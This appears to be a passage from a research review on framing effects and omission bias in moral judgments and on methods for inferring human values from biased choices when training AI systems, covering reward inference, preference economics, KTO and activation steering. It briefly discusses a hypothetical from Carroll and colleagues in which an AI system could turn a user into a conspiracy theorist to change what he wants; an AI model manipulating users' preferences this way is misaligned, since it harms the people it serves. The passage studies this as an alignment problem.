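Whether this difference in verdicts is an error depends on which moral theory is correct. Bartels (2008) explains that only consequences matter in consequentialism, whereas in deontology it also matters whether an act breaks a rule. One such rule forbids knowingly harming an innocent person, even to bring about a better result. If the two doctors' choices really have the same consequences, including their effects on trust in hospitals, a consequentialist has to judge them alike. Condemning only the killing is then a textbook case of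 omission bias to a consequentialist, but a deontologist can accept it as correct.

There are serious arguments both for and against the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that the distinction isn't important, in the right way, to the people who suffer the harm. Someone who is about to die has little reason to prefer being allowed to die over being killed. Colombo quotes Fiona Woollard's point that without the distinction, morality would be either far more permissive or far more demanding than most people suppose. If letting a stranger die to protect one's own projects is sometimes acceptable, killing a stranger for that purpose would sometimes be acceptable too. If killing for that purpose is never acceptable, people would have to make constant sacrifices to save others.

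But deontology doesn't justify every preference for inaction. Suppose a vaccine would kill 5 children in 10,000 and the disease it prevents would kill 10. A rule against harming one person to benefit another doesn't obviously require parents to refuse the vaccine, because it protects the same child it puts at risk. A parent who refuses may be making a mistake under both theories.

Deontology also can't justify different verdicts on the same act. Philosophers may disagree about whether a doctor who switches off a ventilator kills the patient or lets the patient die, but if the facts are the same, the answer can't depend on how the act is described. A person who condemns the act when a report says "killed" and accepts it when a report says "let die" has made a mistake. If Colombo is right about the disease problem, the shift in people's judgments there is a mistake of this kind. Neither theory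 supports the tendency of some chatbots to answer "no" regardless of what "no" means.

A developer therefore takes a side in a moral dispute whether they train omission bias out of a system or leave it in, unless both theories agree on the cases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the narrator in stories of personal conflicts. This gives people still better reasons to change their verdict, because the same events told by a different narrator provide different evidence about what happened. Suppose a man writes, "I shouted at my sister because she had lied to me." The reader has only his word for the lie, and he has an interest in justifying himself. If an uninvolved narrator gives the same account, the reader has more reason to believe that she lied.

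The first-person version may also come across as a request for advice, while the third-person version sounds more like a request for a verdict. A reader who blames the man less when he asks about himself may be responding to this difference.

Some of these shifts can still be errors. If the reader knows that an editor only replaced "I" with "he" in the man's own account, the evidence is the same in both versions, so he deserves the same blame on any theory that applies the same standards to everyone. But a developer who found a change of verdict in ordinary data would have to rule out several good reasons for the change before calling it a bias, while in the disease problem there are few such reasons to rule out.

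### Three tests for a bias

One proposed test is to show people both descriptions and ask whether they stand by their different answers. If someone says they hadn't realised the two programmes were the same and now wants to give one answer to both, there is good reason to discount at least one of their earlier answers. The test relies on people's own standards, so a developer can apply it without choosing a moral theory.

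Asking people to reconsider their judgments fails to separate bias from value when they disown a correct judgment. Suppose someone accepts diverting the trolley and rejects pushing the man. A researcher points out that one person dies and five live in both cases. The participant can't think of a relevant difference and condemns both acts to avoid looking inconsistent. If the acts do differ morally, the participant has given up a correct distinction because they couldn't explain it. The method can also fail in the opposite way, when a person who wants to look consistent invents a reason for a shift that the wording caused.

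Another test is to ask what caused the shift. If a judgment changes because of something unrelated to the moral facts, such as which case came first, the change seems to be a bias, whatever the person thinks of it. This test doesn't depend on people's ability to explain themselves.

But a morally irrelevant cause, such as the order of the cases, can draw attention to a morally relevant fact. *Framing Effects* considers Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory that one trolley case highlights part of the causal structure of the next, which may matter morally. A person who reads the footbridge case first may notice for the first time that diverting the trolley also kills someone who was safe. The order effect would then improve the person's judgment, and a developer who removed it would remove an insight. Researchers also need to know which facts are morally relevant before they can apply this test,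 and people disagree about whether the difference between acts and omissions is one of them.

The remaining test is whether the shift disappears when people have better information. DeKay's complete descriptions, for example, removed more than half of the gap between the two wordings. A developer has good reason to prefer the answers people gave when they had all the facts.

A shift that persists under full information can still be an error, as the remaining 10 points in DeKay's experiment probably are, and a shift can disappear without ever having been a bias. Suppose a reader distrusts the man's story about his sister but believes a neutral witness who tells it the same way. If a recording of the quarrel turns up, the reader judges both versions alike, but was still right to trust the two narrators differently before hearing it.

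The tests are most useful when they agree. For the disease problem, people tend to give up the shift in their answers once they see both versions, and stating all the facts removes more than half of it. The rest probably comes from a phrase that sounds milder. For acts and omissions, many people stand by their different verdicts after comparing the cases, and more information about the outcomes won't settle whether agency matters. A developer can't apply any of the tests to a record of choices alone, because each requires asking a further question or changing the task.

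## Can a learner separate biases from values by observing choices?

A learner can't separate biases from values using choices alone, however many it observes. In an interview for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a last-minute party instead. The person may have given in to a bias or may value living for the moment, and the behaviour is the same either way. To infer values from choices, a developer has to assume something about how people's values lead to their choices. In the disease problem, that assumption can determine which programme the learner recommends.

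### Many values fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's behaviour using a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The learner observes π and must infer R.

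Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, π, and can predict every choice the person would ever make, so further observation can't help. Every possible reward function still fits, because any reward function R can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs π, and the pair reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell what either number is.

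Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, and a planner that ignores its input looks like the kind of trick that this preference should exclude. It doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description of the planner and the reward. They then consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

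- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs π anyway.
- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts from the simplest pair that produces π. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns the program for that pair into a program for π. A few more instructions turn the program for π into a program for any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

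A similar argument applies to reversed values. If we start with the pair of planner and rewards that most people would consider correct, flip the sign of every reward, and have the planner flip the signs back before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A learner that relies on simplicity therefore has almost no reason to think that a person who eats well and exercises wants to be healthy, rather than that they want to be ill and consistently act against that desire.

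The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these few operations take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate account of human bias would have to include, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of reversed values remains.

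People nevertheless infer one another's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A developer could try to collect these assumptions by asking people which of their own choices are biased. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, so the answers could also depend on how the questions are framed.

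*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour and still call for opposite actions from anyone trying to help. In science, by contrast, it may not matter which of two theories is right if they will always make the same predictions.

### Three explanations of 72% and 22%

The disease problem is a small example of this. With β = 1, the standard choice model turns the 72% choice rate for the sure programme under the "saved" wording into a reward difference of +0.94, and the 22% rate under the "die" wording into −1.27. If we treat the students as a single chooser, each row below is an explanation that fits both figures exactly.

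| Explanation | Value of the sure programme minus value of the gamble | Distortion from "saved" | Distortion from "die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taste for certainty, distorted by "die" | +0.94 | 0 | −2.21 |
| A taste for gambling, distorted by "saved" | −1.27 | +2.21 | 0 |
| A value that depends on the description | +0.94 after "saved", −1.27 after "die" | 0 | 0 |

Every explanation uses two numbers, so we can't choose between them by counting parameters. Asking more people would make the two percentages more precise, but it wouldn't help us choose either. Yet a developer who accepted the first explanation would build a system that recommends the sure programme, and one who accepted the second would build one that recommends the gamble. The third explanation doesn't lead to a single recommendation.

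Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the third explanation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, but if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them all the time. Most readers will probably side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues find that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the system's influence seem desirable, so the structure alone may not determine whose evaluation should count. The disease problem is harder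 to judge than Bob's case because neither wording obviously corrupts the reader.

### Specifying the bias in advance

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by building a particular bias into the learner's model of the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this tendency may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

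Evans and colleagues simulate a person walking through a small town to find something to eat. In one scene, she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. If she had preferred donuts, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. Unless her behaviour is very random, their program infers that she wanted to reach the café but didn't foresee the temptation.

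In another test, the person chose the donut shop two times out of three. The program still slightly favoured the conclusion that she preferred the café, giving it a probability of 0.59. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café visit as random error. The 0.59 probability rises if the designer assumes in advance that very random behaviour is less likely.

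Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain similar behaviour. The participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the program's assumptions match common sense, but common sense may be wrong about what the person values.

A developer could treat the disease problem in the same way, by writing Tversky and Kahneman's account of gains and losses into the choice model. Suppose the developer also assumes that raters care only about the expected number of survivors, which is the same for both programmes. The learner then attributes all of the +0.94 and the −1.27 to the wording and infers that raters are indifferent between the programmes. This conclusion comes from the developer's assumption about what raters care about, and the data don't support it over the explanations in the table.

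The donut example also has an advantage over the disease problem because the person's route reveals something about her plan before she gives in, whereas a rater's click on a programme gives the learner no such evidence.

### Learning the bias from data

A developer who doesn't know which biases people have might prefer to learn them along with the values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to imitate the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. The first was that a person plans the same way in similar situations. With only that assumption, the learner could still infer the reverse of the person's values, so they also assumed either that the person's behaviour is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person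 wants in some tasks.

The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted or overconfident, and half of them also acted with some randomness. After inferring the rewards, the researchers planned the best route according to those inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned. They also tested how well each method predicted a person's moves on new grids.

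| How the learner models the person | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assumes random errors only | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 89% | 64% |
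| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |

The last method predicted moves best but was almost useless for finding out what the person wanted. It found a combination of planner and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were wrong. A developer who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have picked the worst one for inferring rewards.

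Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was imprecise. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the reward earned from watching an optimal person rose from about 87% to 98%. They conclude that the imprecision loses more reward than learning the bias gains. Their detailed results support this for people who act without random noise, but not for most who act with it. Across all 12 kinds of people, the exact calculation earned only 72%.

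Neither of the further assumptions settles the disease problem. If the developer assumes that raters are close to optimal and allows rewards to depend on the wording, the learner will favour the explanation that raters' values change with the description, because it doesn't require them to have made an error. If the developer instead uses questions with known answers, the learner can measure how far "saved" and "die" shift raters' answers and subtract the same amount from their answers to the disease problem. But Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, and framing effects vary widely between moral scenarios.

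Horter and colleagues make a related assumption, that biases can hide people's true preferences. They use a language model to judge which labels are biased. On a moral question without a known answer, that judgment would contain the normative assumption.

When choices alone can't separate a person's biases from her values, information about how she decides could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is stronger. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which calculation she had made, as long as the variables meant what their names suggested. With a human, a researcher would have to identify the corresponding parts of her thinking, which is much harder.

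### How much harm does a wrong model do?

A learner can infer more about a person's preferences from biased choices than from perfectly rational ones, if it models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver behind slower traffic. A far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about this preference. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who doesn't care merges normally.

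In one simulation, drivers could have any of four preferences. Watching the most short-sighted drivers provided about half of the information needed to identify the preference, and watching the most far-sighted ones provided less than 1%. In another set of simulations, every bias except one could, at the right strength, make behaviour more informative than rational behaviour. The exception was a bias based on people's different reactions to gains and losses, which are also the standard explanation of the disease problem.

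These benefits depend on the learner knowing the bias. When it wrongly assumed that a biased person made only random errors, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Identifying the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often enough to do better than that. All of these results come from simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't check their inferences on real people, because that would require another way to find out what those people wanted, which would also rely on assumptions.

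Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how accurate the model of the person has to be. They proved that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, and they consider such cases unlikely in practice.

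They then proved a more encouraging result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition means that as the reward for an option rises, people don't switch away from it. If it holds, then:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's. The constant c is larger when choices distinguish more sharply between rewards. In simulations, and in a moon-landing game with data from ten people, better models of the person led to better estimates of the reward.

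Armstrong and Mindermann's result still stands, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward once the true model of the person is known. Their measure of error also requires the true reward. Suppose raters really prefer certainty, with a reward difference of +0.94, but the developer wrongly believes that "saved" is the distorting word. Given the true reward, the developer's model would predict that 96% choose the sure programme after "saved" and 72% after "die". The real figures are 72% and 22%, so the model is badly wrong. But the developer doesn't know the true reward and has to estimate it from the data. The estimate is −1.27, which makes the model's predictions match the real figures exactly, so the developer can't see the error.

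Raters may also still be working out what they think. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods when the person's behaviour improves in specified ways, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. They assume the person is trying to optimize an underlying reward from the start, which may not be true of someone forming a moral view.

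### Rankings that hold in every frame

Economists face the same problem when they want to judge a policy by people's preferences but find that choices depend on how the options are presented. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose keeping only the rankings that a person's choices never contradict. Roughly, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

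Suppose one person would choose the sure programme under the "saved" wording if it saved at least 150 of the 600 people, but under the "die" wording only if it saved at least 280. The gamble stays the same. Under both wordings, a sure programme that saves 300 then ranks above the gamble, and one that saves 100 ranks below it. The original programme, which saves 200, has no ranking because the person's choice depends on the wording.

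Bernheim and Rangel's criterion never overrules a choice, and it doesn't require a theory of which wording causes the error. But it gives no answer when framing changes a person's choice. It may also give fewer answers as the developer tests more wordings, since each new one can undo a ranking. And it requires each person's choices in more than one frame, which preference data rarely contain.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn more when each person answers only once. Their method focuses on consistent choosers, who would pick the same option in either frame. It rests on four assumptions:

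- What a person prefers doesn't depend on the frame.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when a researcher assigns frames at random.
- Consistent choosers pick what they prefer.
- The frame never moves anyone in the opposite direction from everyone else.

In the disease problem, the "die" wording pushes people towards the gamble, but 22% still chose the sure programme. If nobody moves against the frame, these people would also have chosen it under the "saved" wording, so 22% always choose the sure programme. By the same reasoning, the 28% who chose the gamble under the "saved" wording always choose the gamble. The remaining 50% follow the frame. Among consistent choosers, 22/(22 + 28), or 44%, prefer the sure programme.

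The estimate depends heavily on the last assumption. If 10% of people moved against the frame, only 12% would always choose the sure programme and 18% would always choose the gamble, so the share would fall to 40%. In the most extreme case that fits the data, it would fall to zero. The first assumption also matters, because it excludes by definition any value that depends on the description. People who choose consistently can also be mistaken, for example because they misunderstand the probabilities in both versions.

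Even if all four assumptions hold, the half who follow the frame may not share the 44% preference for the sure programme found among consistent choosers. Consistent choosers may include people with firm principles, such as a refusal to gamble with lives, while those who follow the frame may care less or find the two programmes almost equally good. Without further information, the share of all raters who prefer the sure programme could be from 22% to 72%. A majority of all raters would prefer it if more than 56% of those who follow the frame did.

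Goldin and Reck found such a difference in data on company pension plans, where the frame was whether the plan enrolled employees by default. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment.

They suggest two ways to learn the preferences of people who follow the frame. A researcher can adjust for observable differences between them and consistent choosers, or change how strongly the frame affects people without changing what they prefer, for example by varying time pressure. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to reflect would not have worked here, because they didn't shrink the framing effect. DeKay's complete descriptions did shrink it, so his figures allow a rough calculation.

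With the standard descriptions, 52.5% of DeKay's participants chose the sure option under the "die" wording and 23.8% chose the gamble under the "saved" wording. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 69% of consistent choosers therefore preferred the sure option. With complete descriptions, the two figures rose to 65.1% and 25.0%. If the added information made some people consistent without changing anyone's preference, about 91% of the newly consistent people preferred the sure option. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a change of only 1.2 points in the second figure, and it combines four scenarios. But it illustrates how far the preferences of people who follow the frame could differ from everyone else's.

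### Is there a preference behind the frames?

Goldin and Reck's method assumes that people who follow the frame have a preference that the frame hides. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question this kind of assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticize economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If no such agent exists, there may be no underlying preference to find once the effects of psychology are removed.

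The disease problem shows why this objection is serious. A rater can work out by correct reasoning that both descriptions should get the same answer, but not which answer. That must depend on the rater's attitudes to risk and to death, and the wording may change those attitudes.

One reply is that preferences can be corrected without assuming an inner agent who already holds the corrected ones. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural view, a corrected preference is one that fits the person's other attitudes. This answers the psychological objection, but a rater's other attitudes may fit either programme equally well.

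Bernheim avoids the hidden agent by defining welfare in terms of choice, instead of well-being or underlying objectives. Infante and colleagues' objection is weaker against this approach because he makes no claim about what people want beneath their choices. His framework also does not rank the two programmes for a rater whose choice between them changes with the frame.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles. The first is that the preferences that count shouldn't vary with context. The second, consumer sovereignty, gives authority to people's own choices. Economists differ over which principle they use to get from what people choose to what counts as good for them. When a rater's choice reverses with the wording, a developer can't fully follow both principles, because respecting both choices makes the answer depend on the wording,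 and avoiding that means overruling one of the choices.

The objection doesn't apply equally to all raters. Someone who would choose the sure programme under any wording plausibly has a preference that doesn't depend on the frame. Among raters whose choice changes with the wording, some may have a hidden preference and others none, but their choices look the same. Asking them which answer they would keep after seeing both descriptions would add information, but some might construct a preference in order to answer.

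## Which methods reduce framing sensitivity, and what do they give up?

Researchers have tried to reduce framing effects and other biases by changing how much each label counts, or by changing a model's training data, training method, or internal state. These methods work best on questions with a known correct answer. On contested moral questions, they can make a system more consistent, but a developer still has to decide which human judgments to treat as errors.

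### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues lower the rationality parameter β for labels that a language model, acting as judge, suspects of bias. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice, the method sets:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.30 therefore gets β = logistic(3), or 0.95, and one with D = 0.50 gets β = logistic(−3), or 0.05.

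Suppose three raters give the biased answer to a question and one gives the unbiased answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the learned reward favours the biased answer by 1.1. If the judge rates the three biased labels as suspect (D = 0.50) and the unbiased one as trusted (D = 0.30), the reward favours the unbiased answer by about 2.6.

Horter and colleagues used multiple-choice questions designed to elicit 29 biases. They kept one correct and one biased answer for each question, then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train Mistral 7B.

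| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, β = 1 | about 1.7% |
| Biased labels, β adjusted for each label | 67.6% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as fixing it at 1. Trusting all raters less doesn't help when most of them err in the same direction.

The method's success depends on how well its judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, adjusting β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that a poor judge did not make results worse, but accuracy after ordinary training was already so low that it could hardly have fallen further.

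A smaller experiment, with 21 test questions, lowered β whenever the question seemed likely to induce a bias, whichever answer the rater gave. The model was then right 9.4% of the time, about the same as after ordinary training. When β depended instead on the judge's assessment of the chosen answer, the model was right 54.6% of the time. The judge therefore has to know which answer the bias produces, not just that the question invites bias.

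Nobody knows that about the disease problem. Horter and colleagues used an answer key to build the simulated labels, choose k and θ, and score the final model. They also used 20 keyed examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it tended to get the direction wrong. A contested moral question has no answer key for any of these steps.

Suppose equal numbers of people see the two wordings and answer as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. The judge assigns D = 0.50 to the answers it suspects and D = 0.30 to the rest. If we count each answer in proportion to its β, support for the sure programme depends on what the judge suspects:

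| Answers the judge suspects | Support for the sure programme |
|---|---|
| Choosing the gamble after "die" | 75% |
| Choosing the sure programme after "saved" | 19% |
| Both | 45% |

The method in the last row is less neutral than it looks, because it mostly discards the answers that went along with the wording. The remainder is close to Goldin and Reck's 44% among consistent choosers, who may differ from everyone else. In the first two rows, the judge's opinion about which wording distorts people's judgment determines the answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism.

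### Correcting AI labels towards human ones

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents another correction method, which instead treats human labels as the standard and AI-generated labels as the source of bias. For instance, AI judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that come first.

The method needs a large set of AI labels and a smaller set of items labelled by both people and the AI. It uses the smaller set to measure how far the AI's labels shift the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, and subtracts this shift from the loss on the large set. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer reply in 80% of 10,000 comparisons. On 500 comparisons that people also labelled, the AI again picks the longer reply 80% of the time, but people pick it only 60% of the time. The correction removes the extra 20 percentage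 points.

Xia and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping 40% of the labels in several data sets and restoring the correct label for a fifth of the items. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. After ordinary training on the mixed labels, the model's continuation was more positive than the original model's in 83.9% of cases. The correction raised this to 93.3%, compared with 96.1% for a model trained entirely on correct labels.

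This is weak evidence about framing, because random flips favour neither side, while a frame pushes answers in one direction. The "human" labels in the film review task also came from GPT-4o mini, so the result doesn't show that the method recovers people's values.

The two methods could undo each other's corrections. An AI judge might choose each programme in the disease problem half the time, whatever the wording. Under Xia and colleagues' method, the difference from human answers would count as the AI's error. Correcting it would raise the AI's support for the sure programme to 72% after "saved" and lower it to 22% after "die", fully restoring the human framing effect. Under Horter and colleagues' method, the same human answers might then be discounted as biased. Each method can work as designed because the developer has already decided whose judgment to correct.

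### Gains and losses in the training objective

Developers can also build human biases into the training objective on purpose. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its objective on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. In experiments with money, the typical person weighed a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need comparisons. It measures how much training has raised the model's probability of giving an answer, and compares this with a reference point. An S-shaped curve converts the difference into a value, so changes far from the reference point count for little. Separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers let a developer make losses count for more than gains.

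However, both weights default to 1, which leaves out loss aversion. The best results usually came when desirable answers had 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, so weighting gains more heavily worked better than doing so for losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting losses more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output, and conclude that no single objective is best for everything.

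KTO performed well on ordinary benchmarks. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained with direct preference optimization solved 40.0%. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered its score to 49.5%.

The gains and losses in KTO are changes in the probability of an answer, not lives saved or lost, so they don't make a model more or less sensitive to the words "saved" and "die". Any framing effect in the labels remains. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people give contradictory labels, default KTO shifts the model towards the majority's answer. For the disease problem, which answer has the majority depends on how many raters saw each wording.

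*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) later added another human bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They prove that a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, which limits how far one update can change a model, is a special case of a training rule that imitates this tendency. When they built the tendency into several training methods, models trained on stored answers followed instructions as well as models trained on answers generated during training.

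The method's developers had to assume that people misjudge the probability of a model's outputs in the same way as they misjudge gambles with money, and they acknowledge that this may be false. Their results support the method as a cheaper way to train models, but don't show that imitating a human bias brings a model closer to human values.

### Averaging over frames

A developer who doesn't want to say which frame is wrong can weight all the frames equally. The developer has a separate random group of raters judge each wording of a case, then trains the learner to give the average across wordings as its answer to every one. If training succeeds, the system gives the same verdict whichever wording a user chooses.

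In the earlier worked example, an even split between the two wordings produced a system that recommends the gamble about 77% of the time. With crossed frames, the system would recommend it that often under both descriptions, although only 28% of people chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved.

With two options, the winner on average always has majority support in at least one frame. With three, the winner may be almost nobody's first choice in either. Suppose the health ministry adds a mixed programme, which saves 100 people for certain and has a one-in-three chance of saving 300 more. All three programmes then save 200 people on average. Raters might score them like this, out of 10:

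| Programme | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 200 for certain | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One-in-three chance of saving all 600 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

The mixed programme wins even if every rater ranked it second. These scores are invented, but *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a pattern. It proposes that people compare the worst outcomes when a description emphasizes survival and the best outcomes when it emphasizes death. The worst outcomes of the sure programme, the mixed programme and the gamble are 200, 100 and 0 survivors, so the sure programme ranks first and the mixed programme second. Their best outcomes are 200, 400 and 600 survivors, so the gamble ranks first and the mixed programme is again second.

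On this account, the wording changes how people compare options that have several possible outcomes, but not which outcomes they think are better. The average combines two ways of comparing, and it may be that nobody uses both together. The compromise could still be a good choice if people are content with it on reflection. The developer can't tell from the average alone whether it is an acceptable compromise or a statistical accident, and would have to show people the mixed programme and both wordings to find out.

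Averaging ratings of a single act raises the same difficulty. If people rate an act 2 out of 7 for wrongness under one description and 6 under another, the average is 4. A system trained on that average would treat the act as neutral, although hardly anyone sees it that way.

The average also depends on which frames the developer includes. In DeKay's experiment, averaging the "saved" and "die" wordings gives 72% support for the gamble if the descriptions mention only the bad half of the sure result and the good result of the gamble. If they mention only the good half of the sure result and the bad result of the gamble, average support is 16%. Both averages balance the valence of the wording, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

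Training on some crossed frames also means taking a side in a moral dispute. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, such as the one about the injured deer, bringing about a given outcome requires action in one version and inaction in the other. Training a system to favour the same outcome in both removes omission bias, but it also removes the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

The alternative to averaging is to leave the options unranked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats answers that change with the description as a sign that a person may have no clear preference between the options. This avoids inventing a compromise, but it leaves the system with no recommendation on the questions where framing matters most.

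### Changing the model's internal state

Some methods leave the training data alone and intervene while the model is answering. The best-documented example for moral framing is VALIGN, which Hwang and colleagues developed alongside their FRAGILE benchmark. It works on the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has processed so far. VALIGN has three steps:

1. **Find a direction for values.** The researchers ask the model what criteria or values it uses to make decisions, with an instruction to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull. They record the hidden state about two thirds of the way through the network and extract a direction from it.
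2. **Find the directions that framing moves.** They run the same cases with and without temporal or vivid framing, subtract one hidden state from the other, and keep the four directions that account for most of the differences.
3. **Adjust each answer.** They add the instruction to the prompt, push the hidden state in the direction for values, and then remove whatever part of it lies along the four framing directions.

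The method removes the effect of framing with a projection. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 2), and framing changed only the first, the projection would set that number to zero, leaving (0, 2). The model would then give the same answer however much framing had changed the first number.

The table shows how often framing changed the decisions of three small models, averaged over value-laden, temporal and vivid framing.

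| Treatment | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to evaluate objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| General instruction to rely on values, in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

VALIGN had the lowest flip rate for all three models. Asking the models to reason before deciding, telling them to be objective, and steering their hidden states with an existing technique all raised the flip rate. Hwang and colleagues conclude that these simple fixes amplify framing sensitivity.

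The size of the increase suggests that the instruction to be objective may instead have made the answers close to random, in which case the models weren't necessarily paying more attention to the frame. Two random answers to a two-way choice differ half the time. With the instruction, flip rates were 46% to 54% even for vivid framing, which had no more effect than a paraphrase on untreated models.

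One simple fix, a general instruction in the system prompt to rely on values, achieved almost all of VALIGN's improvement for Qwen and about half of it for Llama, but did little for Mistral. Similar instructions at the start or end of the user's message didn't help Llama or Mistral, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested in one position will work in another.

VALIGN's parts also depend on one another. When VALIGN was used without the projection, temporal framing flipped 45.6% of Llama's decisions, compared with 30.2% with no intervention.

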